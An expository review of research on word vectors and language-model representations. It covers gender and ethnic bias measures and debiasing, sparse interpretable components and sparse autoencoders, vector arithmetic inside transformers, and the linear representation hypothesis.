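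| Association | Effect size, word vectors | Effect size, people |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.24 | 1.47 |

European American names were also closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Those names came from a field experiment in which employers who received identical résumés were 50 percent more likely to offer an interview to applicants with European American names.

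As Caliskan and colleagues warn, the two columns are not on the same scale, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. The effect size d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. It cannot exceed 2, and if all four scores in the example were ten times closer to zero, it would still be about 1.9. A large d can therefore come from tiny differences in cosine. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

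For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues calculated how much closer each occupation's word vector was to those of female words than to those of male words. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in each occupation in 2015. For 50 first names that both men and women have, its correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

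This is good evidence that the scale measures something outside the vectors. It also makes the word "bias" ambiguous, because a female score for "nurse" may reflect a belief about who should be a nurse or the fact that most nurses are women.

### A century of American English

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tried to separate the two. They averaged the vectors of each gender's words to get a point m for men and a point f for women, and measured how much closer a word was to one point than to the other. This is almost the same scale again, because

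|w − m|² − |w − f|² = 2w·(f − m) + |m|² − |f|²

and the last two terms are the same for every word. Garg and colleagues used plain rather than squared distances, which changes the numbers but not which point is closer.

In the Google News vectors, these scores accounted for 46 percent of the variation in women's share of occupations, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a set of occupations that crowd workers had also rated, the scores accounted for 41 percent of the variation in women's share and 66 percent of the variation in the ratings. When Garg and colleagues put women's share and the ratings into one regression, only the ratings helped to predict the vector scores. The vectors seem to reflect people's views of an occupation more than the share of women working in it.

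For the historical part, they used nine existing sets of word vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The nine spaces have unrelated axes, but the scores can still be compared because each uses only distances within one space. In every decade the scores correlated with women's share of occupations, and the relationship was stable, with a score of −0.05 always corresponding to an occupation with about 12 percent women. The average score also moved toward neutral between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations. The agreement within each decade is the stronger evidence, because two trends that rise over the same period will correlate whatever their causes.

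The adjectives closest to women also changed. The top three were "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. Comparing the scores of all adjectives between decades showed a break in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. For 230 adjectives, the scores also correlated with how people rated them in surveys from 1977 and 1990.

Single entries are less reliable than the overall pattern. In a similar analysis of ethnic groups, the occupation most associated with white Americans was "smith", which is also a common surname. Garg and colleagues left "smith" out of their regressions.

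Social scientists have since built scales for many other qualities. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a study that placed 20 social groups on scales of warmth, from unfriendly to friendly, and competence, from dumb to smart. Warmth and competence were positively correlated in the vectors, although an influential theory predicts that stereotypes of the two are unrelated or opposed. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied WEAT to vectors from dozens of languages and found stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The method was still in use in 2026, when *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* applied a two-pole gender scale to twelve models, from word2vec to a commercial OpenAI embedding model.

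### Removing the gender direction

If a direction measures gender, deleting it might remove the stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a procedure with two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts the gender component from every word that should be neutral and scales the rest back to length 1:

w becomes (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It makes the two vectors identical apart from gender and places them at equal distances on either side of the neutral point. For example, suppose the first coordinate represents gender, with "grandmother" at (0.6, 0.8) and "grandfather" at (−0.28, 0.96). Equalising replaces both second coordinates with their average, 0.88, and moves the words to (0.47, 0.88) and (−0.47, 0.88). A neutralised word such as "babysit" has a first coordinate of zero, so it is now equally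 similar to both words.

After the procedure, crowd workers found stereotypes in 6 percent of the top 150 she–he analogies, down from 19 percent. The analogy "he is to doctor as she is to ?" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". The score on the MSR analogy questions stayed at 57.0 percent, so the vectors remained as useful by that measure.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained in the neutralised vectors. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words on the original scale, leaving out words like "mother", and used a program to sort their neutralised vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words, and it predicted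 the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent before removal.

They obtained similar results for a version of GloVe that another group had trained to put gender information in the last coordinate, so that users could drop it. Male and female names still differed on WEAT in their associations with career and family. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

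A small example with invented vectors shows why. Let the first coordinate again be gender:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | (0, 0.51, 0.86) |
| receptionist | (0.36, 0.80, 0.48) | (0, 0.86, 0.51) |
| captain | (−0.36, −0.48, 0.80) | (0, −0.51, 0.86) |

Removal lowers the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.90 to 0.88. The cosine between "nurse" and "captain" rises from 0.28 to 0.47, but the second coordinate still separates "captain" from the other two. Anyone who knows the original gender associations of a few words can learn to use that coordinate to predict the associations of other words.

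In real vectors the change is usually much smaller. Occupation words in the Google News vectors had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two words that each have a cosine of 0.08 with it, the direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their dot product, so removing it barely changes their similarity.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". Female-associated occupations also share other contexts, such as caring for people or working in an office, which keep their vectors close together. Even if gender had its own coordinate, as in the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, it could still be recovered from any other attributes that tended to go with it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, for instance that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball"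 than to "football". Their procedure reduced this effect, but they had no measure of how much remained overall.

A classifier's success alone doesn't prove that the remaining information is prejudice. Some of it may be ordinary knowledge about what nurses and captains do, from which one could guess who tends to do these jobs. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program sorting résumés could make the same guess and use it against women, even if it is given no explicitly female words.

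### Do association scores predict behaviour?

Early results suggested that measuring such associations is a poor way to predict bias in programs. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with biased errors in systems built on the vectors. Across several tasks and languages, the two rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The paper still recommends WEAT for describing texts, which is how Garg and colleagues used their scale.

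Part of the problem was that the two kinds of test covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. WEAT then correlated moderately to strongly with bias in coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but hardly at all with bias in detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal bias score for language models, which had predicted biased behaviour well, no longer did so when it was computed from a different dataset (r² = 0.025). These results suggest that an association score is a poor guide to bias involving words and situations outside the test that produced it.

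*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to job postings and found effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45, consistent with the biased behaviour of chat models in its recruitment experiments. But the scores came from two separate embedding models, so they cannot show why the chat models were biased.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used prompts instead of vectors to measure both status associations and their effect on decisions in the same eight language models. When asked to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, seven of the eight models rated elite surnames clearly higher than common ones, by 7 to 62 percentage points. The models then judged identical applications for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities under different surnames. An elite surname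 had a negligible effect in five models and gave a large advantage in none. The correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20, although eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

Experiments that change the association are more informative than correlations. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In most settings, the models' later decisions about credit, employment and income also became fairer. This suggests that the associations affect the decisions, although retraining may also have changed other things in the models.

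In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found directions in language models' internal vectors that represent how expert a user is. Shifting a model's vectors along these directions changed its answers and its hiring decisions. A user's gender, race and social class affected where the model's vectors lay along these directions, even when behavioural tests found no difference between groups.

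## Splitting word vectors into components people can name

A scale such as the one from "he" to "she" measures only a quality that someone has already thought of. Reading a word vector's coordinates one by one is not a reliable way to find out what else it contains, because training leaves the space free to rotate, so the coordinates have no fixed meaning. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) gives an example with vectors from singular value decomposition (SVD). The nearest neighbours of "pear" were sensible words such as "mango", "plum" and "melon", but the top words on the coordinate where "pear" had its largest value were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search".

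### How sparsity fixes the axes

One solution is to require that most of each word's coordinates be zero. Suppose four words are at (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), so each has only one non-zero coordinate. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first word is at (0.71, 0.71), and every word has two. The usual way to impose this sparsity is to add a penalty equal to the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which for the first word rises from 1 to 1.41 after the rotation. All rotations describe the four words equally well, but the total penalty is lowest on the original axes. This works only if the words line up along a few directions, because if they were spread evenly, no set of axes would be much better than another.

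Murphy and colleagues also had a psychological reason for wanting zeros. When people list the properties of a thing, they typically come up with 10 to 20, and they leave out negative facts, such as that dogs have no wheels. Non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) therefore describes each word by a few positive numbers. It starts with a row xᵢ of 2,000 numbers for each word, compressed from co-occurrence data, and looks for the new vectors aᵢ and the matrix D that minimise the sum over all words of

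|xᵢ − aᵢD|² + λ · (sum of the entries of aᵢ), with no entry of aᵢ below zero

Each row of D is the direction of one component, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of D can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise shrinking the word vectors and enlarging D could make the penalty arbitrarily small.

With 1,000 components, a word had about 51 non-zero numbers on average. The largest for "pear" were:

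| Weight | Some of the component's top words |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango |
| 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries |
| 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine |
| 0.08 | kreme, pillsbury, falafel, brownie |
| 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos |

The first three are easy to name (fruit, fruit in the plural, trees), while the last two are vaguer. "Motorbike" had a component for injury lawsuits, with top words such as "attorney" and "malpractice", which reflects what people write more than it reflects motorbikes themselves.

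NNSE matched SVD's best results at predicting people's similarity judgements and brain activity, but it needed about 1,000 components, while SVD needed a few hundred.

### The word intrusion test

People can easily imagine a theme in almost any list of words, so Murphy and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which other researchers had devised for topic models, programs that find themes in documents. In this test, people see the top words of a component mixed with one word from the bottom half of its ranking, and try to pick out the intruder. One of the questions was "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet". The intruder must also rank high on some other component. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) explains that this requirement avoids words that are too rare or specific.

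Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority decided. Guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. The percentages of intruders found were:

| Number of components | SVD | NNSE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27.7 | 85.7 |
| 300 | 46.3 | 92.3 |
| 1,000 | 44.0 | 72.0 |

NNSE had a large advantage at every size. Its components were easiest to read when there were 300 of them, but it performed best with 1,000.

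A high score can also overstate how interpretable a component is. "Quickly" is the only adverb in its list, so people can pick it out by grammar alone. The test also covers only a component's top five words, although with 1,000 components each was non-zero for about 1,800 words. *Word Equations* (2020) came closer to testing the names themselves by attaching a label to each component. People found significantly more intruders when they could see the label.

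### More components than dimensions

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied the same idea to finished word vectors, including GloVe and skip-gram. They expanded vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which more than 90 percent were zero. "Overcomplete" means that there are more components than dimensions, so any vector can be written as a weighted sum of components in infinitely many ways, and the penalty determines which one is used.

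For example, three components in a plane might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8. It is also 2 times the third, with a penalty of 2, so the sparse description uses only the third component.

The longer vectors were more useful and easier to interpret. Across seven tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. In a version without negative numbers, replacing every non-zero number with 1 raised the average slightly further, which suggests that much of the useful information lies in which components a word has. People found 71 percent of the intruders with the longer vectors, compared with 57 percent with the original ones.

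Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that converts a vector into a list of mostly zeros and then rebuilds the original vector from the list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus penalties for too many non-zero numbers. The list had 1,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The percentages of intruders found were:

| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
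|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

Each question offered five words, so guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. Accuracy with the original coordinates was barely higher, as one would expect if their axes are arbitrary.

Faruqui's method did much worse here than in its original test, probably in large part because the two groups chose components differently. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 components whose values varied most in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random. Subramanian's group also gave the method 1,000 components instead of 3,000. Such differences make intrusion scores from different papers hard to compare.

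Readability isn't enough by itself, either. With 2,000 or more components, SPINE's lists became more coherent, but it performed much worse on other tasks. In the extreme case, where every word has its own component, the components would be perfectly readable but contain no information about which words are alike.

### Ambiguous words as weighted sums

SPINE's components for "remote" included one for villages and another for buttons and passwords, so a single vector evidently holds more than one meaning. The group behind the random-walk model of text worked out how. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, imagined going through a corpus by hand and replacing each "tie" with "tie₁" for the garment, "tie₂" for the drawn match, and so on, and then training a vector for each new word. They argued that the ordinary vector is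 close to a weighted sum of these sense vectors:

v(tie) ≈ α₁·v(tie₁) + α₂·v(tie₂) + …

The weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences.

The proof uses a variant of their random-walk model. In it, a word's vector is approximately Mu, where u is the average vector of the words around it, taken over all its occurrences, and M is a matrix that is the same for every word. If 60 percent of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing and 40 percent about sport, then u = 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, and

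v(tie) ≈ M(0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂) = 0.6Mu₁ + 0.4Mu₂ ≈ 0.6·v(tie₁) + 0.4·v(tie₂)

This is surprising, because PMI contains a logarithm, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose "trousers" appears near the garment sense of "tie" 100 times as often as chance predicts, and near the drawn-match sense exactly as often as chance predicts. It then appears near "tie" overall 60.4 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of 4.1 (with natural logarithms), while the weighted sum of the two senses' PMIs is only 2.8. A word's full PMI row is therefore not the weighted sum of its senses' rows, so the claim about short vectors needs evidence.

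In one test, Arora and colleagues estimated M from two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining words from their contexts. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, compared with 0.58 for the plain context averages.

They also merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained. With 1,000 merged pairs, the new GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted weighted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

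For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from the definition and examples in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The word's own vector had an average cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 with the nearest combination of its sense vectors. A random vector of 300 numbers would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest combination of three others, but this is a weak baseline because almost any text about a word's typical topics should exceed it.

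### Discourse atoms

The weighted sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, because one can split a single vector into parts in endless ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by making all words share the same stock of parts. Their program looks for m directions, A₁ to A_m, such that every word vector is approximately a sum of at most k of them:

v(w) ≈ α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α_mA_m, with at most k non-zero weights

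The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current directions and the best directions for the current weights. With k = 1, this would be ordinary clustering, where each word belongs to one group. The word "tie" can belong with both "trousers" and "goalless" when k is larger.

They called the directions discourse atoms, since each seems to stand for something a text can be about. Using 300-number word vectors trained on Wikipedia, they settled on about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. They chose the number of atoms by repeating the process with different random starts. Most atoms reappeared almost unchanged, so merging two runs added few new ones. They discarded about 100 atoms that either had no words close to them or were components of a great many words.

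These are the atoms for two words, each represented by some of its nearest neighbours:

| tie | spring |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The atoms match dictionary senses only loosely. "Tie" has two atoms for sport, and its atom for opera is a mistake, which Arora and colleagues say is common among a word's last one or two atoms. Allowing more atoms per word makes this worse, because the extra weights are too small to distinguish from noise. Most of the weights were positive, although the method didn't require it, which fits Murphy's idea that words have few negative properties.

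Arora and colleagues devised a "police lineup" test of 200 ambiguous words to compare the method with people. The task was to pick out a word's true senses from 20 candidates, each shown as eight related words. For "bat", one true sense was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark", and one false sense was "whereby legal court law lawyer suit bill judge".

When the program chose four senses per word, 65 percent of its choices were correct (its precision), and it found 75 percent of the true senses (its recall). Graduate students who had used English as a foreign language for 7 to 10 years performed similarly. The result is only partly due to the atoms, because the program also used the similarity between each candidate sense and the whole word vector. It needed this second measure because two thousand atoms are too few to cover all the senses in English.

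### From word vectors to language models

Language models give a word a different vector in each context, and researchers soon tried to split these vectors too. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cited Faruqui's and Arora's work and applied the approach to BERT, a 12-layer language model. One component responded to the word "left". At the input it was equally strong for all uses of the word, but by the fourth layer it was strong almost only for the verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier that used only this component's strength recognised the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a version of BERT trained for the task. Other components were unexpected, such as one for measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

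*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) supplied a reason to expect more components than dimensions inside networks. It showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving each its own direction. The next year Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model at Anthropic, and named the papers by Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun as earlier steps in the same tradition. Their autoencoder approximates each internal vector x as

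x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where the d's are directions, the f's are mostly zero and never negative, and b is a constant. Apart from b, this is the same sum as for discourse atoms. *xSense* (2018) had already drawn the connection for word vectors, matching the output weights of a sparse autoencoder to Arora's atoms.

In practice, the two methods differ in how they find the weights. Arora's program searches for the best few atoms for each word, while an autoencoder calculates all the weights in one step, which made training on eight billion vectors feasible. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a thorough search might recover features that the network can't access.

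The right number of components is less clear than it was for Arora. When Bricken and colleagues used 512 components, they found one that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. With 4,096, they found three, including one that responded to base64 encoding readable text, and with 16,384 they found many more. They suggested that there may be no correct number.

Word intrusion is too slow for so many components because people have to judge each one separately. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used a language model as the judge instead, and the sparse components of the small model Pythia-70M were rated more interpretable than every alternative tested.

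By October 2026, a survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), had covered 138 studies. Sparse autoencoders have been most useful for exploration. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as "a valuable tool", and *Latent Terms* (2026) used them to extract a vocabulary for keyword search from neural search models. Results on practical tasks have been weaker. Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported negative results on such tasks and gave the research a lower priority, in a post linked from an entry in the Longterm Wiki.

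A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a vector accurately without finding the right components. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), ordinary sparse autoencoders rebuilt sentence vectors well, but their components matched known concepts, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence, less closely than those of autoencoders trained with the concepts as labels. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can work equally well while finding different features. This is a serious problem for discovering a model's own components, because sparsity was supposed to keep the choice of axes from being arbitrary.

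## Vector arithmetic and concept directions in language models

Word2vec only produces vectors, and researchers do any arithmetic on them afterward. A language model computes with its vectors, so researchers can ask whether it does vector arithmetic of its own. The model starts with a table of one vector per token (a word or a piece of one), then passes the vectors of a text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector according to the words around it. By the middle layers, "mouse" has a different vector in a sentence about cheese than in a sentence about keyboards. In models that write text, the last vector determines the prediction of the next word.

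### Vectors in a narrow cone

Cosine similarity is harder to interpret in language models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, which means the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

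Suppose two words are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their cosine is −1. If every word also has a third coordinate of 3, they are at (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, 3), and their cosine is 0.8. Two words can therefore have a cosine that would indicate near-synonyms in word2vec, even though they are opposite in everything except what all words share. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine of random words in the same layer. Offsets are less affected, because subtracting one vector from another removes the shared part.

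After this correction, a word's vectors in different sentences were less alike in later layers of all three models. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most, although these words are not especially ambiguous, so the models aren't just assigning each word one of a few senses. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's vectors.

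Ethayarajh also made a fixed vector for each word from the main direction of its contextual vectors. The vectors from BERT's first layer scored higher than GloVe on the Google and MSR analogy questions, while those from GPT-2 did far worse. But GPT-2's low score is weak evidence of how the model itself answers such questions.

### An update that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for additions inside the computation. They studied transformers, the design behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector:

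new x = x + o

Because the vector keeps the same format throughout, researchers can apply the model's final prediction step after any layer to see which word the model would give if it stopped there. Merullo and colleagues did this with the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, using a prompt in which they gave the capital of Somalia and asked for the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" for several layers and switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19. They traced the switch to the output of that layer's feedforward part.

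This output could simply stand for "Warsaw", or it could work like an offset from any country to its capital. To find out, they moved it into an unrelated prompt, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", and nothing in the text hints at capitals. When they replaced the feedforward outputs of the last six layers with the one from the Polish prompt, the model predicted "Beijing". They did the same for capitalising words and for putting verbs in the past tense, each time with an update from a single prompt:

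| Task | Right answer became the top word | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

These rates are low, but the test is stricter than the usual analogy test because the model may return the question word. When the update had little effect, the top word was typically still the country or verb from the prompt. The right capital usually moved up even if it didn't rank first, from about 10th place to 3rd on average.

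On a task that required capitalised answers such as "Brown", GPT-2 Medium was 41 percent accurate. Removing the feedforward parts from the top third of the model lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent. Adding the capitalising update in their place raised it to 29.5 percent, and subtracting the update instead lowered it to 0 percent.

The mechanism seems to recall information that isn't in the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feedforward parts from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy on the colour task fell by 73 percentage points, to 1 percent. It fell by only 17 points in a version of the task where the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

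There is less evidence for a general mechanism. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the capitalising update worked well, but the other two had weak effects. The pattern was also absent from GPT-2 Medium for relations in which several words share an answer, such as people and their nationalities. The model still answered 73 percent of those questions correctly, so it must have another way of answering them.

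### Relations that need a matrix

Adding the same offset to different word vectors can't produce the same vector. Suppose the first coordinate of a musician's vector represents the instrument and the second represents the birthplace. Two trumpeters are at (1, 3) and (1, −2), and "trumpet" is at (5, 0). The offset (4, −3) takes the first trumpeter to "trumpet" but the second to (5, −5). Setting the second coordinate to zero and then adding (4, 0) takes both trumpeters to "trumpet".

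Setting a coordinate to zero is a simple case of multiplying by a matrix. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model's route from a subject to an answer is close to such a map:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts the answer. They calculated W from the model's derivatives, which describe how o changes when s changes slightly, rather than training it to give right answers. They averaged the derivatives over eight examples of the relation, then scaled W up by a constant because the derivatives underestimated the changes in o.

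Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Using b alone, which amounts to the old offset, worked less well for every type of relation. For some relations, no linear method worked well. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map reproduced more than 6 percent of these answers. The maps did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and the researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly.

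The map can also be inverted to change the model's answers. To make GPT-J answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one computes the change in s that would turn the output for "trumpet" into the output for "guitar", adds it to the vector for Miles Davis, and lets the model continue. Such edits tended to work for the relations where the map matched the model's answers well (correlation 0.84).

In another experiment, such maps recovered facts that the model's output contradicted. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood repeatedly, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence again without finishing it. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer in 2 percent of cases. Applying the relevant map to the model's vector for the subject, such as the map for capitals to the vector for "England", gave the true answer in 54 percent of cases.

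### The linear representation hypothesis

These results, together with older ones on word vectors, led to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent many concepts as directions in their vector spaces. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) noted that people meant at least three things by it: that the offsets of related word pairs share a direction, that a linear classifier, or probe, can detect a concept from the model's vectors, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output.

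Park and colleagues connected the three through the model's last step. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and each possible next word y has a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The prediction therefore depends on the offset from "king" to "queen". By their definition, a concept such as male–female has a linear representation if the offsets of all word pairs that differ only in that concept are positive multiples of one direction, u. The log odds of "queen" against "king" and of "woman" against "man" are then both multiples of λ(x)·u, so u is a probe for the concept.

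To change the concept, one adds a vector v to λ(x), which changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). This change is positive if v·u is positive. If v is also at right angles to the direction for capital letters, the odds of "King" against "king" stay the same.

The model's predictions don't determine the angles between concepts here either, because stretching the γs and undoing the stretch in the λs, as with word and context vectors, can change the angles without changing any prediction. Parallel offsets stay parallel under such a stretch, so it doesn't affect the hypothesis itself. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem, by which linear properties of this kind hold, under certain conditions, in either all or none of the models that make the same predictions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes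 that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in when two representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues chose a measure of angle that puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. It replaces the dot product x·y with xᵀC⁻¹y, where C is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's vectors. This is equivalent to rescaling the space so that those vectors spread equally in every direction.

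"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS, in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the offsets of true pairs aligned with the average offset of the other pairs far better than offsets between random words did. Random words are an easy baseline to beat, though, since Fournier and colleagues had found similar offsets even among wrongly matched pairs.

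Most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles under the new measure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this happens practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. That is plausible, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2's vectors, typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, the value for a right angle.

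The definition also needs pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has none. A follow-up from Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that it can read them linearly. Even if both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

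### Changing a direction and watching the output

An analogy score can't show whether a model uses a direction, but changing the model's activations along that direction while it runs tests whether the rest of the computation responds. If the output changes as predicted and its unrelated features stay the same, the direction affects what the model does.

How much such a test proves depends on where in the network the change is made. Park and colleagues added their male–female vector to LLaMA-2's final vector for "Long live the". As they increased its strength, "queen" took first place from "king", which fell to fifth and then out of the top five. This follows almost directly from the algebra above, because the only step left after the final vector is its dot product with each word's vector. The same change didn't affect the odds of "King" against "king", which is more informative. The edits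 by Hernandez and colleagues are a harder test, because they change a vector in the middle of the network and the later layers still have to turn it into an answer.

Interventions also need controls. An edit could succeed because it already contains the answer, so Hernandez and colleagues tried inserting the answer's own vector, which had a different effect from their edits. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) removes or isolates groups of directions in Llama 3.1 70B, including on a country–capital task, and compares the effect with that of random groups of the same size.

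### Days and months on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a line. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, with January at (1, 0) and February at (0.87, 0.5), the offset from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). July and August are on the opposite side of the circle, so the offset from July to August is the reverse, (0.13, −0.5). The relation "next month" therefore has no constant offset, but a single matrix, a rotation by 30 degrees, maps every month to the next.

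Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in real models. They grouped sparse autoencoder components that point in similar directions and looked at the shape each group traced out. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

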